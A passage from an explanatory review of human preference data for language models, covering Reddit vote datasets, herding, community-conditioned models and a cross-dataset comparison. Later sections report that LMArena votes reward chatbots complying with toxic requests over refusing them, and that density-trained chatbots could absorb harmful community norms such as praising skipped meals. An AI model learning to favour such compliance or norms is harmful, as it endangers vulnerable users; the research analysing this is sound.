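That failure could also come from a lack of subject knowledge. A model trained on cooking answers may have learned too little about gearboxes to identify good advice about them, even if cooks and car owners value the same qualities in an answer. Comparing r/askscience with r/explainlikeimfive would help to separate the two causes, because their subjects overlap but answers on r/explainlikeimfive are meant to be simple enough for a beginner to follow. If a model trained on one failed on the other, a difference in taste would be the more likely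 cause.

### Who uses Reddit

For its fact sheet on Americans' social media use in 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults between January and June. A quarter said they ever use Reddit. Use is more common among people with incomes of $100,000 or more a year (36%) than among those with less than $30,000 (16%). It is also more common among Democrats and people who lean Democratic (32%) than among Republicans and people who lean Republican (20%), and among Asian adults (43%) than among Black (26%), White (25%) or Hispanic adults (19%).

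SHP contains no posts from after 2022, so an older survey is a better guide to its voters. Pew Research Center's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit* has the 2021 figures:

| Share of US adults who ever use Reddit | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 25% |
| Men | 23% | 27% |
| Women | 12% | 23% |
| Ages 18–29 | 36% | 40% |
| Ages 65 and over | 3% | 6% |
| College graduates | 26% | 36% |
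| High school or less | 9% | 12% |

In 2021 men were almost twice as likely as women to use Reddit, so roughly two thirds of its adult American users were men. By 2026 the share was only a little over half. A developer who trains on SHP today is therefore using votes from a time when Reddit's users were more heavily male than they are now. Some of SHP's posts may come from a period when the imbalance was even greater. In an early survey by Pew Research Center, 15% of male internet users aged 18 to 29 used Reddit, compared with 5% of women the same age.

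Part of the change since 2021 may come from how Pew collected its answers. The 2021 survey was by telephone, while the recent ones also let people reply online or by post. Gottfried and Park (2025) treat comparisons across this change in method with caution in *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025*.

National figures reveal little about any particular subreddit. Users of the baking and engineering subreddits could differ greatly in age and sex, and Stanford says demographic data for individual subreddits are not available. Pew's surveys also leave out teenagers and everyone outside the United States.

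Many people use Reddit without considering themselves part of a community there. In Pew Research Center's *Online Community and Connection in America* (2026), 15% of US adults said they were part of an online community on a discussion forum such as Reddit, Nextdoor or Discord, well below the 25% who use Reddit itself. Many of the people who can vote on an answer in r/legaladvice may have come from a search result and not consider themselves members of any community.

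### Who votes

Reddit normally keeps individual votes private, but users can choose to publish theirs through an older version of the profile page. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) used a collection of these public votes. Its sample has 1,966,122 votes on 518,798 posts in subreddits about politics, jokes, science, gender and sexuality, and teenage life. The most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes, so on average they voted about 55 times as often as the other 90%.

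The people who chose to publish their votes may vote more than other users or care more about voting. The sample also covers votes on posts, not comments, and none of its subreddits is in SHP. But it leaves out everyone who never votes, so the 86% probably understates how concentrated voting is across the whole membership.

An account can vote only once on each comment, so heavy voters gain influence by voting in many threads. If SHP's subreddits resemble those in the sample, a small group of people helped produce a large share of its labels, and occasional voters had much less effect on the model.

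He and colleagues wanted to let a community choose whose taste its feed should follow. They trained a model to predict how particular users, whom they call curators, would vote on a post, given its text and other people's votes. The model was right 81.96% of the time, while the ordinary Reddit score, which follows the majority, was right 65.9% of the time. However, 74% of all the votes in the sample were upvotes, so if the test votes had the same mix, always guessing "upvote" would have beaten the Reddit score. Even so, the score's low accuracy is evidence that a post's total can be a poor guide to what a given member thinks of it.

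He and colleagues also showed how much the choice of voters matters within one subreddit. For r/teenagers, they built separate feeds from the predicted votes of members who were also active in other subreddits. The feed for members who also used r/Feminism included a reminder that the subreddit is not a dating app. The feed for members who also used r/MensRights included a story about a boy whose crush laughed when he offered to be her boyfriend. They picked these examples to bring out the differences, but participants in a field experiment could also tell which group had curated which version of a community. These voters all belong to r/teenagers, so a label pooled across the subreddit would combine their votes.

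The two comments in a pair may not have had the same voters, since one person may upvote the first without scrolling down to the second. It's possible that very few of the voters behind a label compared the two answers.

### How visible scores influence later votes

Reddit users can usually see a comment's score before they vote on it. If a high score attracts more upvotes, the final score partly reflects the first few votes. This herding is hard to detect in ordinary voting data, because good comments also collect upvotes early.

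Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran an experiment to separate the effect of earlier votes from the effect of a comment's quality. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments on a news site to receive an artificial upvote, an artificial downvote or no added vote. They could not name the site for legal reasons, but MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* describes it as similar to Reddit. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups had to come from the added vote.

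An artificial upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely in relative terms. If five readers in a hundred would otherwise have upvoted a comment, about 6.6 would do so after the artificial vote. The effect built up over time, and the final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average. Artificial downvotes had no matching effect, because later users tended to correct them with upvotes.

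The size of the positive effect depended on the topic and on whether readers were looking at the opinions of friends or enemies. Part of the effect came from people changing their opinions, and part from more people voting. Vote totals are therefore an imperfect measure of taste, since a score can rise because a comment has caught the attention of people who would have liked it anyway.

*Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), published in *Science*, says that the influence of earlier ratings creates path dependence, meaning the final result depends on the order in which votes arrive. Two equally good comments can end up with very different scores because one happened to get a favorable vote first.

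An early upvote with the average effect would raise a comment's final score from 12 to 15. If the other comment scored 13, that one vote would change which comment is labeled as preferred. The effect on Reddit may be larger or smaller, since the experiment took place on another site.

SHP's timing rule corrects for the head start that earlier comments get. An earlier comment has had more time to collect votes and benefit from herding, so a later comment that still outscores it has probably earned its higher score. In those cases herding makes the label more convincing, because the later comment scored higher despite it.

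The rule doesn't help when the later comment is the lucky one. An early upvote for the 11:00 answer about the cake could start the same chain of approval, and SHP would record the result as a genuine preference. As its score rose, the comment would also move up the page, where more people would see it. Time is then a poor measure of exposure, because a comment that spends one hour at the top may have more readers than one that spends five hours near the bottom. Keeping only the pairs in which the later comment overtook the earlier one may even have selected for lucky late comments along with good ones.

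The filter used for SteamSHP protects better against herding because it requires the winner to have at least twice the loser's score. If herding had raised only the winner's score, by 25%, the ratio without herding would still have been at least 1.6, and the label would be the same. A few comments may have gained much more than the average, but the filter should remove many of the labels that a single early vote could reverse.

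### What the label measures

SHP's label records which answer gathered more approval, although it was intended to show which is more helpful. The remark about raspberry stains must have scored at least 2 to enter the dataset, even though it gave no way to separate the seeds.

Stanford says that the preferred answer is not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments don't cite anything to support their claims. r/askhistorians is an exception, but it supplies less than 1% of the pairs. Most people who read an answer on r/askvet or r/legaladvice have no way to check it, so they judge it by how convincing it sounds. Stanford also advises against using SHP to reduce harm, because it did not design the dataset to include toxic material from which a model could learn to recognise toxicity.

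Stanford also says that the label may differ from the total that users would produce by voting independently. It cites the herding experiment and says that nobody knows whether seeing a score changes a person's preference permanently or only temporarily. If the change lasts, people who came to like the marmalade answer because others had upvoted it would choose it again in private. If the change is temporary, a model trained on SHP could predict Reddit's scores well and still be wrong about which of two chatbot answers the same people would choose if they saw no votes.

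## Models told which subreddit they are answering

If subreddits differ in what they reward, a preference model should predict votes better when it knows which subreddit they came from. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested this by putting the subreddit's name in front of each question. Its dataset, ComPRed, has about 1.37 million training pairs from 187 subreddits in five themes: science, finance, history, politics, and gender and sexuality. Kumar and colleagues looked for forums that discuss similar subjects but reward different answers, such as r/AskHistorians and the less strict r/history, whereas SHP's creators had looked for forums whose answers have some objective basis.

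They used SHP's timing rule to pick winners, and SteamSHP's limits on the score ratio and the number of pairs per thread. They also dropped pairs in which one comment had more than five times as many sentences as the other, so a model gains less from favouring long answers. The gender and sexuality theme supplies just over half of the training pairs, and history about 2%.

### How much the name helps

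Kumar and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry loss to train preference models from Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta. They trained some models with the subreddit's name and some without it.

| Theme | Test pairs | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 4,263 | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| History | 714 | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Finance | 6,005 | 65.7% | 66.0% |
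| Gender and sexuality | 18,412 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| Politics | 6,431 | 63.4% | 64.2% |

The history gain is about eight more correct pairs out of 714. With that few test pairs, measured accuracy can easily be off by 3.5 points in either direction, so the gain may be luck. For gender and sexuality, the margin of error is about 0.7 points, so the gain of 1.2 points is probably real.

Even that gain is small, possibly because readers of different subreddits share most of their tastes. Readers of r/Conservative and r/AskALiberal may both vote for a clear answer over a muddled one, and a model can learn this without knowing the subreddit. Because ComPRed uses SHP's timing rule, a model could also be recognising late comments, which doesn't require the subreddit's name either.

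It's also possible that the question already reveals the forum. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the subreddit from the post alone and measured its F1 score, which reaches 100 only if the classifier makes no mistakes. It scored 100 for r/dentistry and 96 for r/childfree, but 44 for r/AskALiberal and 31 for r/Conservative. The subreddit's name is therefore redundant for questions about teeth, but often not for questions about politics. Even for those, including the name added less than a point.

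The comments can also reveal the subreddit, since people write for the audience they expect. Each pair comes from one thread in one subreddit, so the test doesn't cover how two communities would judge the same two comments, which is where the subreddit's name should matter most. *CommunityBench* (2026), another benchmark built from Reddit, reverses the task. The model sees the distribution of a community's preferences over several answers and must identify the community. It can succeed only if the communities' preferences differ enough to tell apart.

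Noisy votes make any gain in accuracy look smaller. If accidents of timing and herding reversed a fifth of the labels at random, a model whose true accuracy rose by 2 points would appear to gain only 1.2, because each improvement on a reversed pair counts as a mistake. But random noise can't be hiding a large gain. The model given the subreddit's name matched 64.5% of the gender labels, so noise can't have reversed more than 35.5% of them. Even at that rate, the true gain would be only about 4 points.

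*KARMA* (2026), which uses Reddit scores to train a language model, gave its reward model the subreddit's name and the date and time of posting. The reward model became better at predicting how Reddit users would respond, but the language model trained on it got worse and behaved less consistently. The experiment added the name and the time together, so it doesn't separate their effects. Posting time can help predict votes without being related to the quality of an answer.

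### Writing for a named community

Kumar and colleagues then trained four versions of Llama 2 to write the answers. They trained two only to imitate the preferred comments, one given the subreddit's name and one not. They trained the other two further with DPO, again one with the name (the ComPO model) and one without. To compare two versions, they gave GPT-4 the subreddit's name, a question and each version's answer, and asked which answer would get more upvotes there.

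The subreddit name made little difference to the versions that only imitated comments. The version given the name won 55% of the comparisons in the history theme and between 50% and 52% in the other themes. The name mattered more after DPO. The researchers also gave the ComPO model the wrong subreddit name, drawn at random from the same theme.

| Theme | ComPO's wins against DPO without the name | Right name's wins against a random name |
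|---|---|---|
| Finance | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| Science | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| History | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Politics | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Gender and sexuality | 55.0% | 54.0% |

In the random-name test, the same model wrote both answers, and only the subreddit name changed. The model must therefore have learned something about particular communities, most clearly the political ones.

ComPO's advantage over the nameless DPO model is harder to interpret, because its size depends heavily on whether the two are compared directly or through a third model. Kumar and colleagues also matched both against the imitation model that was given the subreddit's name. In history, ComPO beat that model 64.8% of the time and nameless DPO beat it 65.4% of the time. If GPT-4 had judged all the answers on one scale, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, those results would imply a near tie between ComPO and nameless DPO,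 but ComPO won 62.3% of their direct comparisons. The same thing happened in politics.

GPT-4 may also be poor at judging what each community likes. *VASTU* (2026) gave language models a subreddit's name and description and asked whether a comment would be in the top 5% by upvotes. In one version, the models also received three labelled examples. The paper concludes that language models struggle to recognise the values of online communities.

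Kumar and colleagues therefore checked the results with people. They couldn't recruit enough members of every subreddit, so they hired Reddit users in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and matched them to subreddits where possible. For instance, women judged answers for r/AskWomen and conservatives judged answers for r/Conservative. Of these recruits, 58% at least occasionally used the subreddit they were judging. The others had to browse it for five to ten minutes first.

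Three people compared the two models' answers to each question, with about 30 questions from each of eight subreddits. They chose ComPO's answer 46.5% of the time and that of the model not told the subreddit's name 37.1% of the time, and called the rest ties. The margin was widest in r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%, though from only 29 questions. In r/AskWomen it was 51.1% to 36.7%. The history results were mixed, although GPT-4 had favoured ComPO most there.

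The panel members were predicting a community's votes, not giving their own opinions. The instructions told them to imagine a typical member if they were unsure. They agreed with one another only modestly, scoring 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That score somewhat overstates their agreement, because when more than three people had judged a batch, the researchers kept the three who agreed most.

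The judges also had instructions to treat factual errors as minor. In one example, a user of r/Conservative wanted a news source that is accurate about 90% of the time. The model that was not given the subreddit's name recommended CNN, *The New York Times* and the BBC, among others, while ComPO recommended *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News. All three judges chose ComPO's answer, but their task was to predict popularity rather than assess the sources' accuracy.

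### A separate predictor for each subreddit

For ValueScope, Park and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 13 subreddits by taking DialogRPT, an earlier model of Reddit votes, and training it further on comments from that subreddit alone. Given each comment, the title of the post and the time of posting, the models picked the higher-scoring of two comments 73.9% of the time on average. That is well above ComPO's figures, but the tests used different pairs, and ComPO's preference models didn't have the time of posting.

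To find out what each predictor had learned, the researchers changed one quality of a comment, such as its formality, and measured how the predicted score changed. They had a language model rewrite real comments in five versions, from very casual to very formal, without changing their meaning. Other models then measured how formal each version was. In their illustration, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5. Repeating this for many comments gives a curve for each subreddit that shows how much formality its voters reward.

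In r/democrats, r/republican and r/libertarian, predicted approval barely changes between formal and neutral comments, then falls steeply as comments become more casual. r/libertarian rewards formality the most. In the science forums, predicted approval rises as comments go from toxic to supportive. The rise is steeper in r/askscience and r/asksciencediscussion than in r/shittyaskscience, a parody of r/askscience.

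These results help explain why the subreddit's name added so little to ComPO's accuracy. On these two qualities, related subreddits mostly prefer the same things, but to different degrees. A model that learned only these shared preferences would still pick the right comment in most pairs.

The curves depend on how the predictors score rewritten comments that no Reddit user ever voted on. The researchers discarded a third of the rewrites as faulty, and people familiar with the forums thought 71% of the rest could plausibly appear there, compared with 91% of the originals. Some of the drop in predicted score for casual comments could come from the language model's clumsy slang.

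A subreddit's tastes also change over time, and a model given only the subreddit's name averages over those changes. Approval of humour and supportiveness rose steeply in both r/republican and r/democrats around the 2020 US election, then declined until 2023. After some members of r/wallstreetbets left to found r/wallstreetbetsnew, the new forum came to reward support more and jokes less, while the old one moved the other way.

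Giving the model each forum's written rules may not solve the problem. *The Language of Approval* (2025), which analysed posts from 100 subreddits, found a persistent gap between the written rules and what gets a good reception. Most of the subreddits in ComPRed don't even have a description.

### Learning from what a community accepts

Some communities have no usable vote data, and asking members to compare answers can be expensive. In a support group for people with eating disorders, it could also distress them. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, propose using the community's past replies instead. They assume that the replies a community accepts tend to resemble one another, so that a new reply close to many of them is probably one the community would like. Their method has five steps:

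1. Collect replies that the community has accepted, meaning that they stayed up or attracted votes, answers or shares, along with the posts they responded to.
2. Embed each post and reply, which means turning the text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. For a new post, find the most similar earlier posts (150 of them in the main tests) and take the replies to those.
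4. Measure how densely these earlier replies cluster around each candidate for a new reply.
5. Treat the candidate in the denser area as preferred, and use the resulting pairs to train a chatbot with DPO.

The density of a candidate x is proportional to

(1/n) Σ_j e^(−d_j² / 2σ²)

where n is the number of earlier replies, d_j is the distance from x to the jth of them, and σ controls how quickly a reply's influence fades with distance. Take σ = 1 and three earlier replies. A candidate at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1 from them gets 0.70, and one at distances of 2, 2 and 2.5 gets 0.10, so the first counts as preferred.

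Gerard and Volkova used SHP to test whether density agrees with real votes. They describe choosing five subreddits but report results for seven, only three of which are among those five. They compared their method with a version that ignores the post and measures density among random replies from the whole subreddit, and with the larger SteamSHP model, which was trained on the votes.

| Subreddit | Density among random replies | Density among replies to similar posts | SteamSHP |
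|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhr | 68% | 71% | 75% |
| r/askbaking | 53% | 60% | 65% |
| r/askculinary | 51% | 57% | 72% |
| r/askhistorians | 60% | 72% | 74% |
| r/changemyview | 57% | 61% | 68% |
| r/asksocialscience | 59% | 64% | 80% |
| r/asksciencefiction | 49% | 65% | 72% |

Density came within two points of SteamSHP on r/askhistorians without using any votes, but on r/askculinary it was not much better than guessing. The earlier replies in this test included both the winners and the losers of SHP's pairs, so density measured how typical a reply was rather than how popular. Typical replies may be unusually good on r/askhistorians because its moderators have deleted many of the bad ones.

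Density agreed with the votes more often when the winner's score was several times the loser's, and this correlation was statistically significant in four of the seven subreddits. Gerard and Volkova argue that it rules out a fixed bias, since a measure that favoured one sort of reply regardless of context wouldn't do better on lopsided pairs. But a fixed bias towards long answers could produce the same correlation if voters like long answers and the longest ones win by the widest margins.

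They then used density to train chatbots for four groups of communities without preference labels. Three were eating-disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums. The fourth was made up of communities on VKontakte, a Russian-language network similar to Facebook, that collect and discuss documentation of ongoing conflicts. The datasets ranged from about 43,000 posts on Twitter to 9.2 million on Reddit.

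Three AI models judged the replies for relevance and for authenticity, meaning how much a reply sounded like the community. The density-trained chatbot beat an ordinary one in 72% to 81% of comparisons. A more informative comparison is with a chatbot that simply imitated the same community's posts, because both had the same data. The density-trained chatbot won between 54% and 58% of those comparisons, according to the results table, though the paper's text gives 58.8% for the Reddit community where the table has 53.8%. Experts on each community checked 200 examples, and the AI judges agreed with the experts' majority 78% of the time. Neither criterion measures whether a reply would help someone recover.

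The method fails when every candidate is unlike anything the community has accepted. In one eating-disorder community, members were discussing whether it was safe to buy semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, from pharmacies that mix their own. One candidate reply asked whether there was a shortage of the drug, and the other explained what a keto diet is. The keto reply had the higher density, so it would have counted as the preferred answer.

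### When the community's norm is harmful

A reply can be typical of a forum without most members liking it. Moderators may have deleted the alternatives, and people who disliked the usual replies may have kept quiet or left. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge this objection, saying that acceptance is a description of how norms work in practice, not an endorsement or a sign of consent, and that it reflects the values of the people most able or willing to take part.

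A norm can also be harmful even if most members support it. If the members of a forum routinely praised one another for skipping meals, replies containing such praise would have the highest density, and the method would train a chatbot to write more of them without correcting for the harm. Gerard and Volkova suggest filtering the data beforehand or adding safeguards afterwards. They say that communities still need explicit human supervision if they have harmful norms or are small, polarised or fast-changing. They also warn that people could manipulate the chatbot by coordinating their posts or votes.

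Saying that acceptance only describes what a community approves of is a good defence when the model is used for research. *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment to Online Communities* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2025) tunes language models to imitate particular communities, then measures toxicity and harm as well as authenticity. A model that left out a community's worst habits would be misleading in this kind of research.

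The argument is much weaker once a chatbot talks to community members, because DPO makes the typical response more likely whether or not anyone endorses it. Gerard and Volkova largely accept this. They say the method is a tool for analysis and isn't ready for deployment without governance, the community's consent and some means of redress.

*Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) trained models to predict whether a contribution would score in the top quarter for its subreddit. It showed the predictions to moderators as they worked through their review queue, to help them encourage good contributions. The moderators still made the decisions and could overrule a prediction.

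The best argument for learning a community's norms is that a model trained without them isn't neutral. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models tend to sound liberal and to reflect men's voices more than women's, which may be why giving the model the subreddit's name helped so much in r/Conservative and r/AskWomen. Gerard and Volkova add that outside annotators may misunderstand a marginal community and misrepresent what it considers appropriate.

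Kumar and colleagues warn that models told which subreddit they are answering could learn a community's stereotypes, reinforce echo chambers and alienate members who disagree with the majority. ComPRed is built from vote totals, so it treats each subreddit as if all its members had the same preferences. Kumar and colleagues recommend combining community preferences with methods that present several points of view and with controls that users can understand and change.

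It also matters which parts of an answer follow the community. A chatbot in r/Conservative can reasonably adopt the members' tone, but whether a newspaper is right 90% of the time doesn't depend on who is asking.

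## Reddit, LMArena and three recruited panels compared

Related subreddits mostly reward the same qualities, to different degrees. Larger differences appear between Reddit and the other places where developers get their ratings. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, applied one method to seven preference datasets and concentrated on five:

| Source | Who rated | What they compared |
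|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Users of many subreddits | Comments written by people |
| LMArena | Visitors to a public website | Answers from two anonymous chatbots |
| HH-RLHF | Raters hired for Anthropic | Answers from chatbots |
| PRISM | A recruited panel | Answers from 21 language models |
| Community Alignment | A recruited panel | Four answers from one language model, prompted to express diverse values |

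The Reddit pairs come from SHP-2. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons described earlier.

LMArena was originally called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two chatbots side by side, and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals which chatbots wrote the answers only after the vote. It is free, doesn't pay its voters and at its launch didn't ask them to register, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). It had collected more than 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), and it ranks chatbots by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to those votes. Only the visitor who wrote the prompt votes on each pair of answers, and they see no score for either answer, so the herding that affects Reddit votes can't happen in the same way.

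Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, so their results describe what people like when there is no single right answer.

### How the method finds preferences

Most researchers who study preference data choose features in advance, such as length or politeness, and check whether raters favour them. Movva and colleagues wanted to find preferences that nobody had thought to look for.

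They first convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one answer's list from the other's. The result captures how the answers differ, but people can't interpret it directly. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. Because each pair uses so few, each feature tends to correspond to one recognisable difference, such as the use of emojis. A feature's value is positive if the first answer shows more of that trait and negative if the second does.

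The features are still only numbers at this point, so a language model reads five pairs with high values for a feature and writes a short description of what separates the answers. To check the description, another language model reads 300 other pairs and picks the answer in each that fits it better. The researchers keep the description only if these choices correlate with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 descriptions in each dataset pass.

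The last step is a regression that estimates how each feature relates to the raters' choices:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βD + γL))

Here D is 1 if the first answer shows more of the feature and 0 if the second does, and L is the difference in word count. The training process fits α, β and γ to the votes. The feature's win-rate effect is the gap, in percentage points, between the predicted probabilities for D = 1 and D = 0, with length held fixed. For refusals on LMArena the effect is −31, so if the two answers are equally long, the one that refuses wins about 34.5% of the time. With an effect of +7 and equal lengths, the answer that shows more of the feature wins about 53.5% of the time.

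Including length matters because raters often prefer longer answers, so any feature common in long answers would otherwise look like something people wanted. But the regression holds only length fixed, so two overlapping features can both get credit for the same preference. The effects are also correlations: slang may win votes on Reddit because people like slang, or because the users who write it also tend to be funny. Movva and colleagues point out that a preference model can learn the association in either case.

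On LMArena, predictions from these features scored 0.700 and a preference model trained in the usual way scored 0.716, on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. A few plain descriptions therefore account for nearly everything the model could predict. On HH-RLHF the scores were 0.587 and 0.789, so the list of features for that dataset misses most of what Anthropic's raters wanted.

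In part of the Community Alignment dataset, raters explained their choices. The method never uses these explanations. A language model judged whether each one matched at least one of the features active in that pair of responses. It found a match in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random.

### What each source rewards

These are some of the effects that Movva and colleagues found:

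| Source | Feature of the answer | Win-rate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Slang or informal language | +7 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| LMArena | Refusing the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expressing uncertainty or deflecting | −14 |
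| HH-RLHF | Going along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | −8 |
| PRISM | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions | +36 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |

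Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so similar descriptions in two rows may refer to slightly different things. To compare the datasets more fairly, the researchers chose 12 general features and took 10,000 pairs of answers from each dataset. A language model marked which answer in each pair showed more of each feature. Direct answers and structured formatting did well almost everywhere. On several other features, Reddit and LMArena voters had the opposite preference to the recruited panels. A flippant joke in place of advice made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of it. Reddit users favoured answers that stressed harms and negative consequences, but the Community Alignment panel disliked them.

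A developer who mixes these datasets, as many do, is therefore training one model on contradictory preferences about jokes. The model's score for a joke will depend on how many pairs the developer took from each source.

The descriptions need careful reading because features that sound alike can have opposite effects. On Reddit, "provides long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" has an effect of +29, while "provides detailed multi-sentence responses with explanations" has an effect of −10. Reddit users can't both like and dislike detailed explanations in general, so at least one description must leave out something important about the answers it covers. Two features that describe jokes also have opposite effects, with +3 for a witty one-liner in place of advice and −3 for a curt, dismissive quip. Movva and colleagues recommend reading examples before drawing conclusions from a description.

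### Different people or different answers?

The five groups in the table differ in what they were judging as well as in who they are. Reddit's answers are human-written, and those in the other datasets are mostly machine-written. If a feature does well on Reddit and badly elsewhere, the reason may be that Reddit users have unusual tastes or that people are better at it than chatbots are. The second explanation could easily apply to jokes and anecdotes. A commenter who describes how her own cake collapsed is offering evidence, but a chatbot that tells the same story has made it up. A preference model trained on Reddit votes could reward the invented story as well as the real one.

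Authorship can't explain the whole pattern, because LMArena's answers are machine-written too, yet its voters side with Reddit on jokes. The division is between people who came to a website by choice and people recruited to give ratings. Recruitment may attract people with different tastes, or it may change how they judge. Someone paid to evaluate answers may feel obliged to reward the serious one. Anthropic also collected part of HH-RLHF to find out which answers are harmful, so the penalty for answers that assist with crimes may partly reflect the task rather than the raters' tastes.

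The questions also differ. PRISM's organisers encouraged its panel to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. A person who dislikes slang in an answer about abortion might enjoy it in an answer about cakes. The difference in subject might also explain why certainty helps an answer on Reddit but hurts it in PRISM.

The conflicts Movva and colleagues found may help explain why a preference model trained on Reddit votes matched LMArena visitors' choices only slightly more often than chance. To separate the voters' tastes from the other differences, researchers would need to have Reddit users, LMArena visitors and a recruited panel judge the same answers to the same questions.

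### Preferences a dataset can measure

Raters can express a preference only about features that differ between the answers they compare, which Movva and colleagues call *measurable preferences*. If both answers in every pair are solemn, for example, the votes contain no information about whether the raters like humour. Measurable preferences that also predict which answer wins are called *expressed preferences*. The first two steps of the method find the measurable preferences without using any votes, so a developer can check what a dataset can measure before paying anyone to rate it.

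PRISM and Community Alignment used the same instruction for their panels, to start conversations about values, but got the answers from different sources. PRISM used 21 language models, whose answers on topics like abortion differed mainly in whether they offered any substance. Community Alignment used one model to write four answers with diverse values. These were similar in style but differed in content, with some recommending luxury and others thrift, or some stressing tradition and others social justice. PRISM can therefore show whether people want a chatbot to engage with a hard question, while Community Alignment is better suited to showing which values they want in the reply.

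None of the 25 features that the researchers could describe in the Reddit data concerns refusals, probably because Reddit users who don't want to answer a question don't comment. The strongest preference on LMArena therefore has no counterpart on Reddit, and we can't tell from the Reddit votes whether Reddit users would mind a chatbot that refuses.

Even an expressed preference can be misleading. The Community Alignment panel penalised answers by 34 points for emphasising sustainability, and Movva and colleagues concluded that it was rejecting irrelevant answers. They had looked at the pairs themselves because hostility to environmentalism seemed unlikely in a panel where 75% identify as centre or left-leaning. One person had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The winning answer suggested a classic black tuxedo, while the losing one said that sustainability should come first and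 recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another person, a beginner, wanted help building a website, and the losing answer opened with the environmental impact of web hosting.

Other results from the same panel support them. Its members also penalised luxury (−10) and cultural or spiritual reflections (−25), and preferred answers that did not emphasise technology (+19) or community ties (+20). Luxury and sustainability are different themes, so the panel more likely disliked having any theme imposed on a practical question. One rater even praised a restaurant recommendation for mentioning sustainable ingredients.

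The panel's politics may still have played some part. The sustainability penalty varied significantly with the raters' politics and, less strongly, with their country. It also varied considerably between individuals. If the raters' preferences follow a normal distribution with the mean and spread that Movva and colleagues estimated, about 10% of them favoured the sustainable answers.

The preference model has learned that answers mentioning sustainability tend to lose. If somebody asks how to reduce a household's carbon emissions, the model may give low scores to the answers that person needs, although few of the raters would have done so. A larger sample from the same panel wouldn't help if it contained the same kind of pairs. The dataset would need questions to which sustainability is relevant.

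### Reversing the votes on refusals

LMArena's penalty for refusals has a more direct explanation. Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the highest values for this feature and found that one chatbot had usually declined a toxic request while the other had complied. Voters nearly always chose the one that complied. Answers that avoided sexual content also did worse, by 14 points, and this remained true when the researchers controlled for refusals.

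To see what a preference model learns from LMArena votes, the researchers trained one on them and tested it on the safety section of RewardBench 2. The model scored 8.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it had learned to do the opposite of what the test rewards. They then took the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, flipped the labels so that the refusal counted as the winner, and trained again. With 1,000 labels flipped, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%. Accuracy on the rest of the benchmark, which includes mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

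The researchers drew on two LMArena releases containing roughly 240,000 votes before filtering. Reversing a small number of labels had a large effect, including on chatbot rankings. When the researchers recalculated LMArena's ratings with the reversed labels, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. On LMArena's scale, a gain of 112 points turns an even contest into one that the chatbot wins about 66% of the time.

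On most questions, the corrected model still reflects the preferences of LMArena's voters. On refusals, it reflects the views of the researchers and the benchmark's designers. The researchers decided that certain votes were wrong and flipped those labels, which no longer record anyone's vote, and the designers' idea of safety defined success.

There is a good case for overruling LMArena's voters on refusals. Only the person who asked for an answer judges it, so these votes come from people whose requests a chatbot refused, a group that probably includes few of the visitors who would approve of refusing. People whom the answer might harm have no vote. Developers also need to settle something closer to whether chatbots in general should write lurid stories for anyone who asks, and a voter who wants such a story tonight may not think they should.

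The correction also overrules some votes that seem reasonable. In one pair with a very strong refusal feature, the user asked for an interview with a plane crash survivor whose fellow survivors have mysteriously disappeared. She rubs her bloated belly and calls her memory of them "juicy". One chatbot wrote the black comedy, and the other declined because the request implied harmful acts. Plenty of people would prefer the comedy. A developer who wanted to avoid inventing votes could delete such pairs instead of reversing them, and settle the question of refusals with other data.

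### Who votes on LMArena

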